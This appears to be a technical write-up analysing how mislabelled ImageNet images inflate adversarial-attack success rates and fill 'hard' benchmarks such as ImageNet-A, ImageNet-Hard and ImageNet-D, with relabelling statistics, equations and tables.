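A network that resisted every attack and always output the class of something in the picture would still have an error rate of at least 11% on such a set. This hardly matters for VGG-19, whose error rate on DAmageNet was 99.99%. The ResNeXt-101 with denoising had an error rate of 35.4%, and wrong labels could account for almost a third of its errors.

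Images that show several classes are a separate problem, because their labels are correct but incomplete. More than three quarters of the "desktop computer" images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. *Are we done with ImageNet?* reports that a network choosing at random among the valid classes would match the label on about 30% of these images. Two strong networks matched it on 71%, so they had learned which of the valid classes is usually the ImageNet label. An attack that changes "desktop computer" to "monitor" only overrides that learned preference, and the new output is still correct.

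### What to do with the mislabelled originals

The simplest remedy is to drop the suspicious originals. Both relabellings are available to researchers, so this takes little work, though it discards some images. Keeping only the images whose labels both relabellings accept leaves 39,054, about 80% of those with a clear annotation. That is more than enough to measure how often a classifier outputs its runner-up class, so this is probably the best choice for that purpose. It still misses errors that both groups of annotators overlooked.

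Removing images based only on a network's predictions is riskier. The workers found that 2,524 of the 5,440 images flagged by confident learning had correct labels. Such images have low margins, so removing them would make networks look more robust than they are.

Relabelling keeps more images, but it requires a single right class, and the workers agreed on one for only about half of the errors they confirmed. Relabelling also can't repair existing adversarial examples. If an attack has lowered the score of "orange" on a picture of a lemon, changing the label to "lemon" doesn't turn the result into a proper attack on "lemon". That requires building the example again from the original.

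A test can also accept several labels, as ReaL's accuracy measure does: an output is correct if it matches any class that the annotators accepted. This deals with duplicate classes such as "laptop" and "notebook" and with pictures of several objects. The attack then has to beat all the accepted classes, so the margin it must reduce becomes

(highest logit among the accepted classes) − (highest logit among all other classes)

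A switch from "sports car" to "car wheel" no longer counts, even if a tiny perturbation caused it, which is a drawback when measuring stability. If annotators rejected the original label, it must also be removed, or the test will still reward networks for repeating it.

Human checks are affordable for small tests. The online workers in Northcutt and colleagues' study took about 5 seconds per image, and all the checks for the ten datasets cost $1,623. Experts took 67 seconds per image. Many attack studies use 1,000 images, which two experts could check in about 37 hours of combined work, and they should expect to find about 110 wrong labels. Checking all 50,000 images would take them about 1,900 hours. People can also make mistakes when both the original label and the network's suggestion are wrong. One picture labelled "tick" shows a camel spider, but the workers chose the network's suggestion,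 "scorpion".

Finally, researchers can keep only the originals that every model classifies correctly, as Ozbulak and colleagues did in their transfer study. This needs no annotators, but it removed more than 60% of their images and favoured easy ones. The filter removes a mislabelled original if any model predicts a class other than the label, so the share that remains should be lower than the 6% among ResNet-50's "correct" images. All the models predict the wrong label for each mislabelled original that remains, so any attack that changes a model's prediction to the true class counts as a success.

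## ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A: what happens when a benchmark keeps the images models get wrong

ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-D were each built by collecting many candidate images and keeping those that chosen models got wrong. No attack produced these images. Most are unaltered photographs and sketches, or pictures from an image generator, though ImageNet-Hard also includes some photographs with added noise, fog or snow.

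Keeping the images that models get wrong also collects mislabelled ones, because a correct output is scored as an error when the label is wrong. Attack studies often do the opposite and keep only the original images for which the model's output matches the label. That removes some of the mislabelled images, and the same measurements show how many remain.

### How the makers chose the images

For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, picked 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any confusion between them would be a serious mistake. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle shows more about a classifier than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They also avoided classes that overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee house". Then they proceeded as follows:

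1. Download images that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had tagged with one of the classes.
2. Run two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each image, allowing only the 200 classes as answers. Delete the image if either network gets any crop right or gives the correct class a probability above 15%.
3. Keep at most 15 images of each confusion, because a few pairs, such as "Persian cat" and "lynx", were far too common.
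4. Have graduate students choose clear images that show only one of the classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 dragonfly images. Keeping only those the networks misclassified left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions reduced that to 1,452, from which the students chose 80. The finished dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images across all its classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly, while DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, got about 2% right.

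Some of these images are hard only because the object is small. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the ImageNet-A images and cropped them to the centre, which raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from nearly zero to 14.58%. For their own benchmark, the researchers wanted images that stay hard at any zoom, so they cut 324 crops from each candidate (36 sizes at nine positions). They kept the image only if CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, got every crop wrong. This test is strict because CLIP gets at least one crop right for 96.78% of ordinary ImageNet images. Part of that figure is luck, since even random guesses would often hit the label in 324 attempts.

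The 13,925 candidate images for ImageNet-Hard came from six existing test sets, including ImageNet, ImageNet-A and a collection of sketches, and from ImageNet photographs with six kinds of corruption added. Taesiri and colleagues deleted 295 that nobody could classify, such as a completely black picture labelled "great white shark". One of them flagged another 3,133 as ambiguous, and the team removed 2,280 of those after 41 students reviewed them. They also removed 370 images from near-duplicate classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". They estimated that 14.7% of the labels on the remaining 10,980 images were still unreliable.

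Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated the candidate images for *ImageNet-D* with Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". They combined 113 kinds of object with 547 backgrounds, textures and materials. CLIP classified about 94% of the results correctly, so they kept only images that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all got wrong. Each image's label is the object named in the prompt, which Stable Diffusion doesn't always draw, so students checked the images. Online workers then answered whether they could recognise the named object and whether the object shown could be used as the one named. The workers' agreement was 91.09%, and 4,835 images remained.

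The same benchmark includes a test in which chat models that accept images choose between the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP ranks highest, which on these images is CLIP's own output. LLaVA chose correctly 49.65% of the time, which is about chance, and MiniGPT-4 did so 71.96% of the time. LLaVA may have done so badly because it processes images with a CLIP network.

### Wrong labels among the failures

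Guo applied many such screens to ImageNet's relabelled validation images, using 103 classifiers as filters, to find out how many wrong labels the screens collect. The main figures use ReImageNet. The table shows increasingly strict screens built from 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Screen | Images that pass | Wrong labels among them | Wrongly labelled images that pass | Correctly labelled images that pass |
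|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |
| One ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 27.6% | 59% | 19% |
| At least 50 of 66 fail | 11.5% | 42% | 44% | 7.5% |
| All 66 fail | 3.8% | 61% | 21% | 1.6% |

A short equation connects the columns. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of all images that pass the screen, and c the share of wrongly labelled images that pass it. Out of N images, f × N pass, and π × c × N of those have a wrong label. The share of wrong labels among the images that pass is therefore

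θ = π × c / f

This gives 11.1% × 59% / 23.5%, or about 28%, for the single ResNet-50 and 11.1% × 21% / 3.8%, or about 61%, for all 66 classifiers. θ more than doubles because going from one classifier to 66 divides f by about six but c by less than three.

The two shares fall at different speeds because a correctly labelled image drops out as soon as any of the 66 classifiers recognises the object, while a mislabelled image drops out only if some classifier outputs the same wrong label.

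Of the images that all 66 classifiers miss, only 11%, or 204 images, show a single correctly labelled object, which is what a benchmark maker wants. Another 61% have wrong labels, and 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier can name one of the others and be marked wrong. For 71% of the whole group, at least one classifier outputs a class that is in the picture.

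Guo also ranked all the images by the classifiers' average probability for the label and took as many from the bottom as the failure screen had selected. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, and 77% had also been selected by the screen. A strict failure screen thus works much like a label-error detector such as confident learning, except that the benchmark maker keeps the flagged images as test questions.

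ReaL, the other relabelling, gives an even higher share of wrong labels, 69%, among the images that all 66 classifiers miss. In an earlier study, *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) tested 11 very different models and found that at least ten of them missed the same 11.5% of validation images. They thought label errors had only a minor influence on these shared misses, but they relied on errors flagged by software. The second-strictest screen in the table also lets through 11.5% of images, and 42% of those have a wrong label according to ReImageNet.

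Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, had a panel of five review all 676 apparent mistakes that a large vision transformer made on 20,000 validation images. For 298 of them (44%), the model's output was right or debatable, or the label was wrong. For example, the model answered "fly" for an insect labelled "bee", which was in fact a bee-fly, a kind of fly. The labels already allowed several answers per image, so the original single labels would have produced even more false mistakes. Still, the panel judged about 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes to be obvious.

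Wrong labels probably had less influence on which images passed the failure screen for the 2019 release of DAmageNet. The tested networks classified most of the clean originals correctly, so most images passed because the perturbation made the networks misclassify them.

### Wrong labels among the images a model gets right

Images that don't pass the screen are the ones the model classifies "correctly", and the same quantities give the share of wrong labels among them:

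π × (1 − c) / (1 − f)

For ResNet-50 this is 11.1% × 41% / 76.5%, which gives the roughly 6% in the last section. This result is calculated from Guo's published figures and depends slightly on rounding. If ResNet-50 misses 25% of the images and 28% of those have wrong labels, then mislabeled images that it misses account for 7 of the 11.1 percentage points. The other 4.1 points are among the 75% of images it gets right, which gives about 5.5%.

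Wrong labels make up 18% of AlexNet's mistakes, but 42% of the mistakes made by the most accurate of the 66 classifiers. Given their accuracies of 56.5% and 88.4%, about 6% of the images AlexNet gets "right" have wrong labels, compared with about 7% for the best classifier.

Attack studies that keep only correctly classified originals can still include images with these wrong labels. For example, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses one ImageNet validation image per class and computes the success rate only over those that the model classified correctly before the attack. A typical ResNet-50 would match the label on about 765 of these 1,000 images. About 46 of those labels would be wrong, and an attack could be counted as successful for changing the model's output to the correct class. Each model also matches the labels on a different set of images, so success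 rates for two models are computed over partly different mislabelled originals.

### Applying the benchmarks' rules to relabelled images

Guo noticed that the share of wrong labels depends mostly on how few images pass, and much less on how the screen achieves this. For screens that require more and more classifiers to fail, the fitted curve is roughly

θ ≈ 1.48 × π × f^(−0.42)

with f as a fraction. Each time f halves, the share of wrong labels rises by a factor of 1.34. When a single classifier has to fail on more and more random crops instead, the factor is 1.49.

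Guo then applied versions of the three benchmarks' rules to the ImageNet validation images and compared the results with the curve for each type of screen. The table includes two versions of the ImageNet-A rule, both applied to the 10,000 validation images in ImageNet-A's 200 classes. The prediction for the last row was calculated from the published curve.

| Rule | Wrong labels before | Images that pass | Wrong labels among them | Predicted |
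|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D: four models fail | 11.1% | 10.8% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet-Hard: CLIP fails on 324 crops | 11.1% | 3.3% | 53.6% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-A: ResNet-50 fails on ten crops, 200 classes allowed | 6.5% | 2.3% | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| The same, all 1,000 classes allowed | 6.5% | 6.9% | 28.1% | about 32% |

These numbers describe the rules, not the published benchmarks, which use other candidates and went through human checks. The first row is relevant to an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who collected ordinary ImageNet images that their chosen models all misclassified. Another version of CLIP classified only 11.09% of these correctly, compared with 21.9% on ImageNet-D. They took this as evidence that generated images expose failures about as well as real ones. But if they used the same four models, around 40% of the real images probably had wrong labels, which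 would explain much of the low accuracy.

ImageNet-A's rule passes the fewest images, but far fewer of them are wrongly labelled than the curve predicts, because the rule allows only 200 classes. About 30% of wrongly labelled images and 5% of correctly labelled ones pass when all 1,000 classes are allowed, compared with about 8.5% and 2% under the 200-class limit. The limit removes both kinds of image at a similar rate, so it makes the rule stricter without increasing the share of wrong labels among the images that pass.

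Suppose "orange" is one of the 200 classes and "lemon" isn't. A network shown a lemon mislabelled "orange" would normally rank "lemon" first and "orange" second. With "lemon" unavailable, it outputs the runner-up, which matches the label, so the image is excluded from the benchmark. The same happens to a correctly labelled orange that the network would have mistaken for a lemon.

The rule for ImageNet-A also selects a different kind of hard image, in which the labelled object is small. In the correctly labelled images it keeps, the object typically covers 21% of the picture, compared with 44% for all images of these classes. This fits Taesiri and colleagues' finding that enlarging the images improved accuracy. ImageNet-Hard excludes nearly all such images, because at least one of its 324 crops usually frames the small object well.

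### Checking the published benchmarks

About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet's validation set, so the relabellings apply directly to those images. Guo matched 5,646 images to their originals by comparing small thumbnails. ReImageNet has a clear annotation for 5,464 of these, and for 32% of those, none of the labels that the benchmark accepts names anything the annotators found in the picture. The share is 33.5% for unaltered copies and 28.1% for corrupted ones.

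That is more than twice the 14.7% that Taesiri and colleagues estimated for the whole benchmark, though they don't describe how they made their estimate. ReaL supports the higher figure. Its raters rejected every proposed class for 39% of the matched images, compared with 6% of the whole validation set.

Nobody has relabelled the sketches and the images from other sources in ImageNet-Hard, or the images in ImageNet-A. Guo had one volunteer check 200 images from each group without seeing any model's output.

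| Images | Clear answers | Wrong labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Hard, other sources | 143 | 41% | 33–48% |
| ImageNet-A | 140 | 10% | 5–16% |

The volunteer marked many images as unclear, so the share of wrong labels in ImageNet-A could be anywhere from 7%, if all the unclear images have correct labels, to 37%, if none do. On 29 test images with known answers, the volunteer called no correct label wrong but missed 4 of 14 wrong ones, so the true shares may be higher. Correcting for the missed labels gives 57% for ImageNet-Hard's other sources and 14% for ImageNet-A, with wide uncertainty. Some of the ImageNet-Hard labels that the volunteer called wrong may correctly name objects that nobody could recognise from the photograph. In ObjectNet, one of ImageNet-Hard's sources, the labels come from how people took the photographs, and the volunteer rejected 66% of those labels.

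ImageNet-A's label error rate of 10% is no higher than ImageNet's 11.1%. A fairer comparison is with the same 200 classes in ImageNet, where 6.5% of labels are wrong. That rate is also within the interval for ImageNet-A, so the check found no clear increase, but it can't rule out a doubling.

Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of wrong labels in ImageNet-A another way, using the 3,541 images on which two strong models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, agree. The models' shared answer contradicts the benchmark's label on 14.80% of these images. When the models agree on ImageNet images of the same classes, their answer contradicts the corrected label 2.57% of the time, which measures how often both make the same mistake. Applying the difference to the 3,541 images gives 433 wrong labels, or 5.8% of the benchmark. This estimate assumes that the models make shared mistakes equally often on both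 sets. Since ImageNet-A consists of images chosen because models get them wrong, shared mistakes may be more common there, and the estimate may not be a lower bound, as Volkov and colleagues call it.

The two benchmarks differ partly because ImageNet-A leaves out many of the classes that annotators confuse, so its classes had fewer wrong labels from the start. With only 200 possible answers, the screen also collected fewer labeling errors than its strictness would suggest.

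But its rule still gave 24% wrong labels on ImageNet's images, so the students' selection probably mattered too. They picked the clearest images from a long list, 80 out of 1,452 for dragonflies. For ImageNet-Hard, the reviewers started with every image that had passed the screen and removed the doubtful ones, leaving about 80%. An image that nobody noticed would therefore stay in ImageNet-Hard, while ImageNet-A included only images that a student had picked. This explanation is untested, since ImageNet-A's candidates came from other websites and nobody seems to have measured how many candidates had wrong labels before the students chose.

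Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol checked larger samples. Each model received an image, its label and a few alternatives, and Guo counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. On ImageNet images from strict screens, 86% of the labels they rejected were wrong, but they found only 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they rejected 4.0% of 600 labels and found only one of the 14 wrong labels the volunteer had identified. A low count of rejected labels from such models is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark has few wrong labels.

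### How corrected labels change accuracy and rankings

On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, the best of the 103 classifiers scores 62.5% with the benchmark's own answers. Guo rescored it in two ways:

- Lenient scoring adds the classes that ReImageNet's annotators found and keeps the original label as an accepted answer. Accuracy rises to 70.5%.
- Strict scoring accepts only the classes that the annotators found, and leaves out images with no ImageNet class. On the remaining 4,767 images, accuracy goes from 64.3% to 65.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

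Lenient scoring can only raise accuracy, because a classifier that repeats a wrong label still gets credit. Under strict scoring, 26% of the best classifier's errors become correct answers, but 13% of its correct answers become errors. These changes nearly cancel out because the classifier started with more correct answers than errors. Its original accuracy was therefore about right, even though wrong labels had caused many correct answers to be scored as errors and almost as many incorrect answers to be scored as correct.

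The rankings change little. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree and is 1 when they are identical. It is 0.93 between the original ranking and the one under strict scoring, so about 3.5% of pairs of classifiers swap places. None of the top ten moves more than two places. CLIP, whose mistakes defined the benchmark, ranks last of 103 with the original answers and rises only to 101st under lenient scoring of this half.

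Lenient scoring raises the best result on the whole benchmark from 42.2% to 55.5%, though the scoring of half the images then depends on the two AI judges. It also changes one conclusion about CLIP-type models. With the original labels, 22 such models score on average 3.7 points below what their ImageNet accuracy would predict, but with the corrected labels they score 2.1 points above it. This reversal depends on the judges' corrections, because on the half of the images that people relabelled, the models still score below the prediction, by 8.4 points instead of 12.5.

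ImageNet-A has become easy by comparison. The best classifier gets 91.5% of a 600-image sample right, close to estimated human accuracy. If around 10% of the labels are wrong, some answers counted as errors must be correct, and some counted as correct must repeat a wrong label.

### Other image sets

Guo's curve comes from a single set of images. It also works for new classifiers on those images, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points for two model families that weren't used to fit it. On other image sets it can be far off.

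One of these is ImageNet-V2, 10,000 images that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. Among the images that a single ResNet-50 misclassifies, the curve predicts that 27% have wrong labels, and a separate human relabelling found the same share. Among the images that all 66 classifiers misclassify, the curve predicts 46%, but the relabelling found 67%.

The curve also predicts too few wrong labels on CIFAR-10, where only 0.8% of the test labels differ from most human votes. The strictest CIFAR-10 screens keep between 13 and 36 images, about half of them wrongly labelled. Over all the CIFAR-10 screens, the curve's average error is 10.1 points. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers rarely miss a correctly labelled image, so many of the images they do miss have wrong labels. As classifiers improve on ImageNet, wrong labels could also make up a larger share of the images its failure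 screens keep.

A benchmark maker can avoid most of the problem by checking the images after the screen. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers miss and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirm as showing only the labelled class. The 36 classifiers not used in the screen average 22% accuracy on the 5,735 images, 44% on the 444 confirmed images and 79% on the whole validation set. The confirmed images are still hard, but there are few of them. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers miss, both relabellings confirm only 41.
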